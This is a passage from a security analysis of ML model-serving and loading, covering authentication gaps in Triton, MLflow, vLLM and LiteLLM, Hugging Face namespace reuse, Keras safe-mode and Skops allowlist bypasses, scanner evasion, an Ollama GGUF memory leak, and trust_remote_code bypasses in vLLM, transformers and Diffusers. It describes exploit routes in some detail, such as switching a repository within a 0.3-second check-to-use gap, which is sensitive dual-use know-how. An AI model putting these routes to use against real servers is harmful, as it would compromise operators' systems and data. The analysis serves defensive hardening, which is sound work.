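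Triton can't distinguish between users who share the same secret. If five engineers and two automated jobs have it, the operator can't withdraw one engineer's access without giving everyone else a new secret. The secret also doesn't protect the model folder when Triton runs in polling mode.

### MLflow's login

MLflow has an optional username and password login. In some versions, it didn't cover the whole server, though an operator who turned it on might reasonably assume that it did.

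CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* describes how unauthenticated users could list, submit and cancel jobs on an MLflow server that had authentication enabled. MLflow handles older URLs with the Flask framework and newer ones with FastAPI. When MLflow ran behind the uvicorn web server, the FastAPI part checked credentials only for paths that began with `/gateway/`. For other paths, it found no permission rule and allowed the request.

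A related flaw, CVE-2026-0545, could lead to code execution through the same job endpoints. The attack worked only if the operator had enabled job execution and approved at least one function for jobs to run, so not every server with the broken login was vulnerable to it.

MLflow's developers released a fix for CVE-2026-2652 in February 2026, but the CVE wasn't published until May 15. CrowdSec, which collects attack reports from its users' machines, recorded the first attempt to exploit it on July 20, followed by 352 signals from 129 addresses over 17 days. CrowdSec attributes the campaign's small size to the small number of exposed MLflow servers.

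CrowdSec argues that a login with this flaw is worse than no login, because the administrator believes the server is safe. Anyscale had the same worry about Ray, and it is a fair one. But the login still protected other parts of MLflow, which would also have been exposed without it.

MLflow also came with a default administrator password. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026) gives this flaw a severity score of 9.8 and says the password was in `basic_auth.ini`, the login's settings file. An attacker who knew the password could log in to any server whose operator hadn't changed it and run code as the administrator. CISA's assessment, reproduced by GCVE (2026), recorded no exploitation, but attacks might be hard to notice because a login with the default password looks much like a legitimate one.

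A login also couldn't help with bugs in code that MLflow ran before checking who was calling, such as CVE-2025-11201.

### Putting a gateway in front

NVIDIA expects Triton to run behind a gateway. Revoking one person's access is easier with such a gateway than with a shared secret. The gateway can also reject requests for functions that outsiders don't need.

Attackers can also target the gateway itself. Wiz discovered a flaw, CVE-2026-59822, that made part of LiteLLM accept any token, even a single letter. When the token check failed, LiteLLM created a user with no restrictions instead of rejecting the request. Attackers exploited the flaw on Wiz's honeypots and also tried LiteLLM's default master key in case an operator had never changed it.

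Attackers had good reason to target the gateway, because LiteLLM can hold keys for every model provider it connects to. Another flaw let attackers run commands through a feature for testing connections to outside tools. Wiz reports that other researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to attacks that combined this flaw with a second bug to bypass the login. A plain reverse proxy that forwards only a few approved addresses is probably safer for protecting a loading interface than a gateway with many features and stored keys.

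Both kinds protect only the traffic that passes through them. If another program in the same cluster can connect to the inference server directly, it can skip the gateway's checks. The operator needs network rules that let only the gateway connect to the server.

### What vLLM's API key covers

vLLM shows how a server can require a key and still leave sensitive functions open. An operator can set an API key when starting the server, and callers then have to include it in their requests. But in version 0.26.0, vLLM checks the key only if the requested address begins with `/v1`, `/v2` or `/inference`. Other functions on the same port don't require it.

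| What a caller can do | Address | Does the key protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with the model | `/v1/chat/completions` | Yes |
| Load an adapter, if the operator has enabled runtime loading | `/v1/load_lora_adapter` | Yes |
| Run the model through an address meant for Amazon's SageMaker | `/invocations` | No |
| Update the model's weights | `/update_weights` | No |
| Pause the model for everyone | `/pause` | No |
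| Call internal functions, in development mode only | `/collective_rpc` | No |

An attacker without the key can't load an adapter, but may be able to update the model's own weights. vLLM provides the update function for reinforcement learning, and neither it nor the function that sets up the weight transfer requires the key. The attacker might still have trouble supplying weights that fit the model, and replacing weights isn't designed to run code. But the key ought to cover the update function, because it can change every answer the model gives.

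The key has a different weakness for adapter loading, because it gives people who use the model the same access as people who manage it. Suppose a travel company runs a chatbot on vLLM and turns on runtime adapter loading so that its engineers can add languages. The company's website needs the key to send customers' questions to the model, so anyone who steals the key from the website can also call the function that loads adapters. The thief would still need an adapter in a place vLLM can read.

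With TorchServe, the same company could give the website an inference token that didn't allow model loading. With vLLM, it would need a reverse proxy to separate inference from loading. The proxy could forward chat requests from the website, accept adapter requests only from the engineers' network, and block all other requests.

vLLM recommends this arrangement and advises operators to list the addresses they want to allow rather than the ones they want to block. New versions and plugins can add addresses, and a list of blocked addresses would miss them. An endpoint plugin's functions, for example, don't require the API key unless they fall under one of the protected prefixes or the plugin has its own check.

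vLLM can also open ports that its API key does not protect. Its optional gRPC interface lets callers run the model without authentication. PyTorch's distributed features, which vLLM sometimes uses even on a single machine, can open a port on all of the machine's network addresses. The vLLM project therefore tells operators to use a firewall that admits outside connections only to the main server port.

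### What authentication does against each attacker

Authentication works well against outside callers if it covers every function that can change a model and nobody can guess the credentials. The MLflow attacks support this, because a stranger couldn't use CVE-2026-64849 on a server with the login turned on. The failures described above mostly came from servers with no login, default passwords, and checks that skipped some addresses. An operator can fix all three without giving up model loading.

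Authentication does much less against someone authorised to load models. It can limit how many people have that right, and individual accounts make it easier to trace a malicious load and withdraw one person's access. But TorchServe can't distinguish an engineer who was given a management token from someone who copied it from the engineer's laptop.

Authentication does nothing against an artifact author, as with the hospital's transcription model. Requiring a manager to approve every load request might help if the manager had someone inspect the model first, but the protection would then come from the inspection.

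The practical value of authentication therefore depends on how often attackers steal loading rights or legitimately have them. Internet scans can't measure this because they observe servers from outside. Honeypots are a little more informative, since attackers on Wiz's LiteLLM decoys searched for the master key. But honeypots don't show how often attackers use a stolen key to load a model elsewhere.

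Organisations could get part of the answer from their own records. They could compare the accounts that can load a model, directly or through a registry or watched folder, with those that have loaded one in the past three months. If 200 accounts have the right and six have used it, the organisation has granted it too widely. They could also count the applications that only need predictions but hold a key that allows loading.

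Token theft is harder to measure. Incident reports would help if they recorded whether the intruder loaded a model with no credentials, with a stolen token, or with an account that should never have had permission. Many reports mention only that an attacker "gained access" to an AI server. Researchers could also plant decoy management tokens where real ones tend to leak, such as code repositories and container images, and record how long it takes before someone tries to load a model with one.

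## Whether control modes and allowlists limit what loads

A stolen token lets an attacker load a model only if the server accepts load requests. Operators who never change models while the server is running can turn off these requests. Operators who need to change models can limit where the models come from or what their files may contain.

### Switches that turn loading off

| Setting | Default | What the default prevents | What someone can still do |
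|---|---|---|---|
| Triton's control mode | `none` | Load requests, and any effect from changing the model folder while Triton runs | Change the folder and wait for a restart |
| TorchServe's `enable_model_api` | Off | Registering or deleting models after start-up | Change the archives or settings that TorchServe reads at start-up |
| vLLM's runtime adapter loading | Off | Loading or removing adapters over the network | Change the files of an adapter that vLLM loads at start-up |
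| vLLM's `VLLM_PLUGINS` | Unset | Endpoint plugins | Install any other kind of plugin |

According to NVIDIA, Triton's `none` mode tries to load every model in the repository at start-up and then ignores any changes. An attacker who can write to the repository can still plant a model there, but it won't run until Triton restarts. If the cluster automatically replaces failed servers, crashing the server might be enough to get the model loaded.

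`explicit` mode accepts load requests, and Protect AI warns that running code through these requests is still possible "by virtue of design" on a patched server. At start-up, `explicit` is stricter than `none` because Triton loads only the models that the operator has named. A planted model with a new name would not load then, but an attacker could get around this by overwriting a named model.

In `poll` mode, Triton rejects load requests, but anyone who can write to the repository can still add or replace a model. Someone testing only over the network may therefore think `poll` is as safe as `none`. Triton swaps in a new version without interrupting service if it loads, and keeps the old one running if it doesn't, so users may not notice either a successful attack or a failed attempt. NVIDIA advises against `poll` mode in production for a different reason. Triton may read the repository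 while someone is halfway through changing it.

An operator can turn on model registration in TorchServe through the configuration file, an environment variable or a command-line option, but there is no command-line option to turn it off. If the configuration file turns registration on, the server accepts new models even when the start command doesn't mention the setting. Checking only the configuration file isn't enough either, because the command-line option overrides it.

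An attacker may also be able to supply the configuration file. Unless the operator specifies one, TorchServe looks for `config.properties` in the folder it is started from, according to PyTorch's configuration guide. Anyone who can put a file there could turn registration on at the next restart.

vLLM has two conditions for loading adapters at runtime. The operator must start the server with `--enable-lora` and also set the environment variable `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING`. With only `--enable-lora`, vLLM can use adapters that the operator listed at start-up, but the load endpoint isn't available. Few people are likely to do both by accident, although some will copy both from a guide.

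The environment variable also enables LoRA resolvers, which load an adapter when an ordinary request names it. vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins* lists `VLLM_PLUGINS` as both required and optional for these resolvers, and says that vLLM loads all available plugins if it is unset. An operator who wants only the load endpoint should therefore set `VLLM_PLUGINS` explicitly. The guide's example folder stores an adapter's weights in a `.bin` file, which usually means PyTorch's pickle-based format. A folder that seems to hold only numbers could therefore contain pickles, and its safety would depend on how strictly vLLM reads them.

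`VLLM_PLUGINS` is an allowlist of plugin names. Setting it to an empty value blocks even the general plugins, which vLLM otherwise loads automatically. Hugging Face's *How to Build a vLLM Plugin* explains that these plugins run before the model loads. A check on the model would therefore come too late to stop them.

The allowlist keeps out plugins that an operator never meant to use. It gives less protection against a hostile package, since each package names its own plugins and could use a name already on the list.

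Turning off runtime loading blocks both outside callers and anyone with a stolen token from loading a model, and nobody has to judge whether a model is safe. The main drawback is that the operator has to restart the server to change a model. Turning off runtime loading also doesn't protect against a hostile model that a trusted person has chosen to load at start-up.

### Approved addresses

An operator who needs to load models at runtime can limit which sources the server accepts them from. TorchServe's allowlist is the `allowed_urls` setting. According to PyTorch, it accepts every web address and the local file system by default. Kroll reported that version 0.11.1 blocks remote addresses until the operator lists some, but PyTorch writes in its security policy for that version that TorchServe accepts models from all addresses by default. An operator who turns registration on should fill in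 the list rather than rely on either account of the default.

PyTorch's example allowlist is much too broad. It approves every address that begins with `https://s3.amazonaws.com/`, a general address for Amazon's storage service, where anyone with an Amazon account could put a hostile archive. A safer entry would include the name of the operator's own storage bucket. The entries are also regular expressions, in which an unescaped full stop matches any character, so an operator who follows the example's style could accidentally approve a lookalike domain.

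The check has also had a bug. NVD's *CVE-2024-35198 Detail* describes how an attacker could use certain characters in a web address to get an unapproved file into TorchServe's model store. The attacker could then refer to the file by its local name, so TorchServe had no web address to check. Version 0.11.0 fixed the bug, according to Debian's *CVE-2024-35198*.

### How an approved address can deliver a hostile model

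Even a narrow, working source allowlist checks only where a model comes from, and the files at that address can change. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes a way to change them on Hugging Face without breaking into anyone's account.

A model's address on Hugging Face consists of its publisher's name and its own name. When a publisher deletes its account, a stranger can register that publisher's name and upload a hostile model under the old address.

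If the publisher deleted everything, servers that need the model fail to download it, which gives their operators some warning. There may be no warning if the publisher first transferred its models to another organisation, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one and the servers keep working. If a stranger then registers the old name and uploads a model at the old address, the redirect stops and the servers get the stranger's model instead.

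Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on two cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI offered a catalogue of Hugging Face models that Google had verified as deployable, but the publishers of some no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model that connected back to their own machine. When they deployed it from Google's catalogue, they gained access to the container running it, which had only limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. The researchers told Google in February 2025, and Google now checks for abandoned models daily.

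The attack works only if the owner of a name has given it up, so it threatens users of a defunct start-up's model more than users of a model from Meta. The researchers found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects, but they don't report any real attacks. vLLM's resolver for Hugging Face has the same weakness, because its allowlist identifies repositories by name.

### What pinning and signing add

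Pinning a model to a commit hash prevents this kind of replacement. Git calculates the hash from the files and their history, so someone who takes over a publisher's name can't upload different files with the same hash. The server either gets the original files or fails to load the model. OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* passes on this advice and also recommends keeping models in trusted storage instead of fetching them from a third party.

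With pinning, someone has to approve a new hash for every update. Signing lets an operator accept updates from a particular publisher without approving each hash. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The signing software lists the hash of every file in a model and signs the list with NVIDIA's private key, and anyone can then check the model using NVIDIA's public certificate. Because one signature covers the weights, settings and tokenizer, an attacker can't keep the signed weights and swap only the tokenizer.

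A valid signature shows who signed a model and that nobody has changed it since. Checking signatures would expose a stranger who had taken over an abandoned name, or an intruder who had altered files in a company's storage. The check wouldn't have protected the hospital from the malicious transcription model if the model's author had signed it.

A signature also helps only if someone checks it. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that NIM, the company's packaged inference software, automatically compares downloaded files with their checksums but leaves the signature check to the user. Triton Inference Server's *Triton Checksum Repository Agent* is an example add-on that verifies checksums before a model loads. Operators who use it need to protect the expected checksums as well as the files, since someone who can change both can make them match.

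Signing would be most useful if the server refused any model that the company's own release team hadn't signed. An attacker with a stolen loading token would then also need the team's signing key. Few other measures help this much against someone authorised to load models. The team could also inspect each model before signing it.

### Safe loading in Keras and Skops

Some loaders limit the code a file can refer to, which is meant to make unknown files safe to open. Digregorio and colleagues examined two of them, Keras's safe mode and Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models. Both describe models in JSON instead of pickle and are meant to offer some safety while still letting one file contain a complete model. The researchers read the source code and found six flaws that each let a model run code while loading.

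Keras's safe mode blocks Lambda layers, which can contain arbitrary Python code. Attackers could bypass it by naming other functions in a model's JSON file, until Keras 3.9 restricted the file to trusted modules, mostly Keras's own.

The approved modules included Keras's internal tools. Digregorio and colleagues made a model that used one of these tools to turn off safe mode, then called Keras's own loading function to open another model without the protection. This let the model run code even though the allowlist worked as intended. Andrey Polkovnichenko of the security company JFrog independently found a related attack that used an internal function to download files.

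Keras's developers narrowed the list again by letting models take from approved modules only the types of object that Keras is meant to save, and by blocking several internal tools by name.

Google's security team declined to fix the remaining Keras flaw, in which Keras ignored safe mode for an older file format. The team had stopped treating safe mode as a security boundary after the flaw involving internal tools, and it told the researchers, "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection." The Keras developers nevertheless extended safe mode to the older format.

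Skops shows the user any types in a model that it doesn't already trust, and the user must approve them before the model loads. In two flaws, Skops checked one name and used another. A model could present a harmless type, such as an integer, while reaching through an approved object to Python functions that run text as code. Another model could label a function from Python's operator module as part of scikit-learn. A careful reviewer could have approved both models, because the names Skops displayed looked harmless. Skops 0.12.0 fixed these flaws.

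Skops also had a tool for writing model descriptions, which opened the model first. If the file wasn't a ZIP archive, the tool silently loaded it with joblib, a library based on pickle, regardless of the file's extension. Since version 0.13.0, the user has to allow this explicitly.

The flaws in Skops and the older Keras format are ordinary bugs, and fixing them doesn't require a different allowlist. The attack through Keras's internal tools is stronger evidence against class allowlists, since every function it used was on the list. Approving a module means approving everything in it, including functions that developers add later.

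A lack of CVEs is poor evidence that a loader is safe. Before this study, safe mode and the current Keras format had no CVEs, and Skops had only one, but that may be because few people had looked. The researchers also found that Keras's developers had fixed an unsafe use of pickle in January 2025, almost a year after someone reported it to a bug-bounty platform, without publishing an advisory.

Many users also don't get the fixes quickly. In the three weeks after Keras 3.9 came out in March 2025, it was the most downloaded version, but two versions from 2023 ranked second and third, with 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads. Automated builds probably account for many of these, so the figures don't show how many people were at risk.

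### What scanners catch

Scanners try to identify malicious models before anyone loads them. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a demonstration of each of their six flaws to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. They did not try to disguise the files. Hugging Face ran four scanners on each upload and used the most serious result as the final label.

Hugging Face labelled three of the six files "Unsafe" and gave one no final label because a scanner never finished. It labelled the other two, which exploited the naming flaws in Skops, "Safe", even though none of the scanners supported the Skops format. Hugging Face could avoid this mistake by labelling such files "not scanned".

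Scanning also labeled two harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained Lambda layers. The scanner Picklescan relied on file extensions, so it flagged a malicious pickle with a `.pkl` extension but reported the same file as "not a pickle" when the extension was `.skops`.

Many scanners look for functions on a list of dangerous ones, which makes them easier to evade because Python usually has several ways to do the same thing. *PickleBall* describes a test pickle that wrote to a file using a less common set of functions. ModelScan, which examines a file without running it, missed the pickle because those functions weren't on its list. ModelTracer, which runs a model and records what it does, missed the pickle because the tool didn't count writing a file as malicious. ModelTracer caught another test pickle, but only after the harmful code had run, so the tool would need to run on a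 machine with nothing worth stealing.

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) searches for gaps more systematically. It identifies 22 ways machine-learning software can end up loading a pickle, 19 of which the scanners missed entirely. It also lists 133 existing functions that an attacker could misuse, and even the best scanner missed up to 89% of them.

Scanners still had serious gaps a year later. *ShadowPickle* (2026) tested three kinds of disguised attack on five open-source scanners, using 3,000 malicious and 3,000 harmless models, and found that the attacks evaded the scanners effectively. The researchers also uploaded five malicious examples to each of four model-sharing sites. One kind of attack got past all the commercial scanners on Hugging Face, which by then had five scanners in total. ModelScope and GitHub flagged nothing because they had no scanners designed for models.

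These researchers were deliberately looking for files that scanners would miss, so their results don't show how many real attacks evade scanners. Many attackers probably reuse known methods, which a scanner can catch, and scanning takes few resources. But an operator shouldn't load an unknown model just because a scanner found nothing.

False alarms are also a problem, because malicious models are rare. Ali and Case found that about one in 2,600 recent uploads to Hugging Face was malicious. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of harmless models, it would produce about 26 false alarms for every malicious model, and people would be tempted to ignore its warnings.

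### How the word "safe" affects users

Digregorio and colleagues also asked their 53 survey participants to rate, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would be running the same loading script with its security setting off and with it on.

| Setting | Average comfort with it off | Average comfort with it on | People worried about code execution with it off | People worried with it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
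| Keras `safe_mode` | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 | 8 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 | 13 |

Both settings block real attacks, so people had reason to feel safer with either one on. But they relaxed more about Keras, whose setting has the more reassuring name, even though PyTorch's setting permits far less. Four of the eight people who still worried about Keras worked mainly in cybersecurity. PyTorch users also have to get the model's architecture code separately, and some may have seen that as a risk in itself.

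Thirty-nine of the 53 also said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site that scans its files. Such users could easily have trusted the "Safe" label on the two malicious Skops models.

The researchers recruited people partly through social media, and seeing both versions of a script may have prompted participants to give different answers.

### A bug in reading a file without code

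An attacker can exploit a server with a model that neither contains nor names any code. Ollama uses GGUF, a format for storing a language model's weights and settings. A GGUF file records the size of each array of numbers it contains. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes CVE-2026-7482, in which an attacker uploaded a file whose recorded array sizes were far larger than the data it contained.

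The error took effect when Ollama quantized the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. Ollama used the stated size without checking it, so it read past the end of the real data and copied whatever was next in memory into the new model. That could include other users' conversations, or passwords and keys from the server's environment variables. The attacker could then send the new model to another machine using Ollama's normal publishing feature.

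The attack required no login, and the flaw has a severity score of 9.1. The Hacker News reports that Ollama's developers used a package that bypasses the protection their programming language normally provides against reading the wrong part of memory. Version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw. According to Cyera, the fix compares the stated size with the actual amount of data before quantizing.

Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed to the internet, far more than Xu and colleagues found in their daily scans.

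A class allowlist couldn't have prevented this attack, because the file didn't refer to any classes. A source allowlist wouldn't have helped either if the attacker could upload the file directly. But the flaw leaked memory rather than running the attacker's code, and the developers could fix it without rejecting any legitimate model. Formats like GGUF and safetensors are still much safer than pickle, as long as operators keep updating the software that reads them.

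### Whether a class allowlist can hold

A class allowlist is probably easier to defend when it has to permit less. PyTorch's weights-only mode permits little more than arrays of numbers and simple types, so reviewers have few functions to examine. Keras, by contrast, has to permit enough to rebuild almost any network made from its layers.

PyTorch's weights-only mode has a better record than Keras's safe mode. It blocked every malicious model in the tests for *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, a separate 2026 study by Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues. But the mode had flaws in older versions of PyTorch, and known attacks are easier to block than an attacker who has studied the allowlist.

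Researchers could test the lists more directly by checking whether PyTorch, Keras, Skops or *PickleBall* permits any of the 133 functions from *The Art of Hide and Seek*, and whether an attacker could use the permitted ones to run code. Finding none that an attacker could use would be encouraging, although there may be other dangerous functions that nobody has listed.

With a short allowlist, reviewers could try to work out everything the permitted functions can do when an attacker chooses their inputs. They would have to repeat the work whenever developers added a function. This might be practical for weights-only mode, but much less so for a library as large as Keras.

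Developers could also pay researchers to attack the current versions for two years and then look at how each successful attack worked. If the loader had failed to apply its list, they could fix that bug. If the attack used only permitted functions, as the one on Keras's internal tools did, the list itself would be too broad. Several more attacks of that kind on Keras, and none on weights-only mode, would be a good reason to trust only very short lists.

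Skops needs a further test because its users can add to the allowlist. Researchers could give data scientists a useful model that requires them to approve twenty additions to the allowlist, one of them dangerous, and count how many people approve all twenty.

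## Whether refusing remote code stops it from running

Leaving a trust flag off does not always stop a model's own Python from running. The flag is off by default in vLLM, transformers and Diffusers (Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio). Yet between December 2025 and July 2026, advisories described ten flaws in five programs that let a model's Python run without the operator's permission.

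An artifact author can exploit all ten flaws, and requiring a login doesn't prevent this. In one of the vLLM cases, the code runs before the server handles any requests (NVD, *CVE-2026-22807*, 2026).

### vLLM needed three fixes

CVE-2025-66448 was in vLLM's code for Nemotron Nano VL, a family of models that combine a language model with a separate vision model. To set up the vision model, vLLM imported the Python class listed in that model's `auto_map` entry. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026) explains that vLLM did this without checking the trust flag. As usual with `auto_map`, the code could also come from a second repository.

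vLLM 0.11.1 fixed the flaw. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-66448*, the developers deleted the faulty class and the file that contained it. Other parts of vLLM could still import code from a model in the same way.

One of them was the code that chooses a class to run the model when vLLM starts. According to OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026), it imported the code listed in a model's `auto_map` entries, again without checking the flag. This flaw, CVE-2026-22807, was broader because it wasn't limited to one family of models. It also worked with models in a local folder. It affected vLLM from version 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0.

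In March 2026 another advisory, OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), reported CVE-2026-27893. vLLM's developers had hardcoded `trust_remote_code=True` in the code that loads part of each of two models, Nemotron VL and Kimi K2.5, so vLLM ignored the operator's setting for those parts. Both earlier fixes were already in place, but neither changed these lines. Version 0.18.0 corrected them.

The same mistake has a second CVE number, CVE-2026-4944. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* calls it an "incomplete fix" for the two earlier flaws. That is a little harsh on the developers, who had fixed the code in those reports, but it is accurate for operators. An operator who installed version 0.11.1 because of CVE-2025-66448 was still exposed to the other two flaws, and one who then upgraded to 0.14.0 was still exposed to the last. According to OSV's version ranges, every release from 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 had at least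 one of the three flaws.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* says the flaw affects its AI Inference Server and OpenShift AI products when they use Nemotron VL or Kimi K2.5. A company that has never used either model may still be exposed. vLLM gets a model's architecture from the model's own settings, so an attacker could probably label any malicious model as one of the two.

### Two other servers that turned the flag on

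SGLang, another engine for running language models, could override transformers' refusal to run remote code. It first loaded a model's tokenizer with the operator's `trust_remote_code` setting. If transformers didn't recognise the tokenizer's class and returned a general-purpose one, SGLang tried again with `trust_remote_code=True`. It logged nothing when this happened, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-7669*. The person who reported the flaw loaded the same model directly with transformers, and the malicious code did not run, according to VulDB's *Submit #799263*.

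The flaw affects SGLang up to version 0.5.9. According to NVD's record, the developers did not respond to the report, and no fixed version is listed. The record gives a severity score of 6.3, compared with the reporter's 9.8, and describes the attack as difficult. That description is hard to reconcile with the report, in which the attacker only has to add a custom tokenizer to a model and get someone to load it.

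OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2609* (2026) reports that a third engine, LMDeploy, hardcoded `trust_remote_code=True` in several of its loading functions, with no option to change it. Operators who assumed that Hugging Face's documented default of False applied to LMDeploy would have been wrong. Version 0.13.0 fixed the hardcoded setting.

### How a settings file led to a downloaded package

Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* traces CVE-2026-4372, the most widely publicised flaw in transformers, to three decisions that each looked harmless. The flaw didn't involve `auto_map`.

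The transformers library copies the fields in a model's `config.json` into a Python object that holds the model's settings. It accepted almost any field, including private ones that only the library was supposed to set. One of these, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selects the code for attention, the calculation a language model uses to relate the words in a text to each other.

Transformers can also download faster versions of this code, called kernels, as Python packages from Hugging Face. If the private field contained something that looked like a repository's name, transformers downloaded the package from that repository and imported it. The kernel loader did not check the trust flag, so the package's code ran even if the user had refused remote code.

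The developers had seen part of the danger. The transformers library replaced the public version of this field with the user's own choice when it read a settings file, and removed the private version when it saved one. But it did not remove the private version from a file it was reading, which is where an attacker would put it.

Pluto says the flaw affects versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only if the optional `kernels` package is installed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) gives a wider range, all versions before 5.3.0. Pluto's range is probably right, since its researchers identified the change that introduced the flaw.

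Since version 5.3.0, Transformers has ignored two private fields when it reads a settings file and required the trust flag for kernels from outside `kernels-community`, an official Hugging Face organisation. Pluto criticises the first change because a list of forbidden fields works only if the developers have thought of every dangerous one. It would prefer a list of permitted fields.

The second change is stronger because it applies however a kernel's name reaches the loader. But it still lets transformers download and run code from `kernels-community` with the flag off. That is a reasonable default for most people. An operator who wants no downloaded code should not install the `kernels` package.

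### How many people were at risk

Pluto counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable transformers versions during the roughly 27 weeks before the fix. In the same period, people downloaded the `kernels` package about 1.7 million times, less than 1% as many. The attack needed both packages, so the smaller number is the better guide to exposure.

Neither number is a count of victims. Automated builds inflate both, while a company may copy a library to a thousand servers after a single download. Some of the `kernels` downloads probably went to machines with a version of transformers that wasn't vulnerable. Someone with both packages was in danger only if they loaded a malicious model that used this flaw, and Pluto doesn't report any attack that used it.

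Pluto argues that the need for `kernels` "concentrated rather than reduced the risk", because GPU servers with valuable credentials are the machines most likely to have it. The requirement may have concentrated the risk on those servers, but it must also have reduced the number of people exposed. Pluto also writes that every GPU-accelerated setup has the package by default. If so, one would expect far more than 1.7 million downloads.

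Pluto found that vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads nearly three months after the fix. Hugging Face had released the fix ten days after Pluto's report, but the CVE didn't become public until 81 days later, so organisations that relied on CVE scans got no alert in the meantime. The release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" in a list of kernel fixes, without giving its severity.

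The slow upgrades may be due to compatibility problems as well as the late CVE. Three of the six most downloaded versions of transformers are vulnerable 4.57 releases. Their users could get the fix only by moving to a new major version, which can break other code.

### A model that supplied its own permission

CVE-2026-5241 affected LightGlue, the image-matching model for which transformers later dropped remote code. LightGlue uses a second model to find the points it will match, and transformers loaded that model using a `trust_remote_code` value from LightGlue's own settings. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), the value came from the downloaded `config.json` and overrode the user's choice, so a model's author could allow remote code even when the user had refused it.

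SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-5241* reports that the fix removed the field from LightGlue's settings and stopped passing it to the second model. The advisories differ on which versions need the fix. GitLab lists all versions before 5.5.0, while OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) lists only 5.2.0. A scanner using OSV's record could miss a vulnerable installation of 5.3.0, for example, whose owner might have upgraded because of the kernel flaw.

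### The gap between check and use

A program can check something correctly and still be unsafe if it then acts on something else. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Zaban and Shani, who work for the security company Zafran, describe several such flaws in Diffusers in *FaceHugger* (2026).

A Diffusers model can include a custom pipeline, which is Python code that connects the model's parts. Diffusers loaded such a model in two steps:

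1. The download step fetched the model's settings file and checked whether it called for custom code. If it did and the flag was off, Diffusers stopped with an error. Otherwise it fetched the remaining files.
2. The loading step read the settings again from the disk, worked out which pipeline to use, and imported its code if it was a custom one.

Only the download step enforced the trust flag, so an attacker needed a model that looked ordinary during the download but turned out to have custom code during loading.

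CVE-2026-44827 affected users who didn't name a custom pipeline. The download step correctly treated the name as missing, but the loading step converted Python's empty value, `None`, into the word "None" and looked for a Python file with that name. If the model's author had supplied one, Diffusers imported it. The file could also define a working pipeline, so the user would get normal images and have no reason to be suspicious.

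In CVE-2026-45804, Diffusers requested the settings file first and the other files a moment later, and by default each request fetched the latest version. If the attacker changed the repository between the two requests, Diffusers checked a harmless version and then loaded a malicious one. Zaban and Shani measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026) gives about half a second.

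Nobody could hit such a short gap for a chosen victim, but the owner of a popular repository could switch it to the malicious version and back repeatedly until somebody's download fell in the gap. If 10,000 people a day download a model for the first time, evenly spread over the day, there is one download about every nine seconds. A 0.3-second gap then gives each switch roughly a 1 in 29 chance of catching somebody, so an attacker who switched every ten minutes would catch about five people a day.

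The attacker would need to own or hijack a popular repository. People who began downloading while the malicious version was up would get an error message about custom code, and one of them might report it. Pinning the model to a commit hash prevents the attack, because both requests then return the same version. The attack also fails if the model is in a local folder or already in the cache.

Local folders had their own problem, though. CVE-2026-44513 covers three more ways around the check, listed in OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026):

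- If the user took the model from one repository and the pipeline from another, Diffusers looked for custom code only in the model's repository.
- If the model was in a local folder and the pipeline was on Hugging Face, Diffusers skipped the download step, and the check with it.
- If a model in a local folder had custom code for one of its parts, Diffusers skipped the check for the same reason.

The two routes that involve a pipeline on Hugging Face worked only if the user named the attacker's repository as the pipeline's source, so the user had at least chosen to take something from it. The remaining route is more worrying for a company that copies models into its own storage as a precaution, because loading from a local copy made Diffusers skip the check.

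Diffusers 0.38.0 fixed all of these flaws. Its developers moved the check into the function that handles every import of a model's code, whether from Hugging Face or a local folder. If the flag is off, Diffusers now refuses to import a custom file, regardless of the result of the download step. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-45804* adds that the developers also had to pass the user's setting to other loading functions. The release came out about six weeks after Zaban and Shani's report.

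The researchers found a related gap in transformers that affects people who have turned the flag on. Transformers records which commit a model's settings came from, but some of its loading functions request the latest version of the code. A user who has read and trusted one version could end up running a newer one. Transformers warns that it has downloaded new files, but runs them anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem. Setting `code_revision` to a commit hash should prevent it.

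### Why the same failure kept recurring

These libraries import code from models in many places, and each place has to check the remote-code flag and use the value the user set. Models that contain other models add more such places. Nemotron's vision model and LightGlue's keypoint detector both needed a second loading step, and the programmers who wrote it did not carry over the user's refusal. New architectures arrive every week, and the people who add them are mostly trying to get the model to work.

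The ten flaws don't all have the same remedy:

| What went wrong | Flaws | Would a check at the point of import have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never checked the flag, or checked it before settling what to import | CVE-2025-66448, CVE-2026-22807, CVE-2026-4372, CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804, CVE-2026-44513 | Yes, if the check also covered kernels |
| The program replaced the operator's setting with True, or offered no setting | CVE-2026-27893, CVE-2026-7669, CVE-2026-46432 | No |
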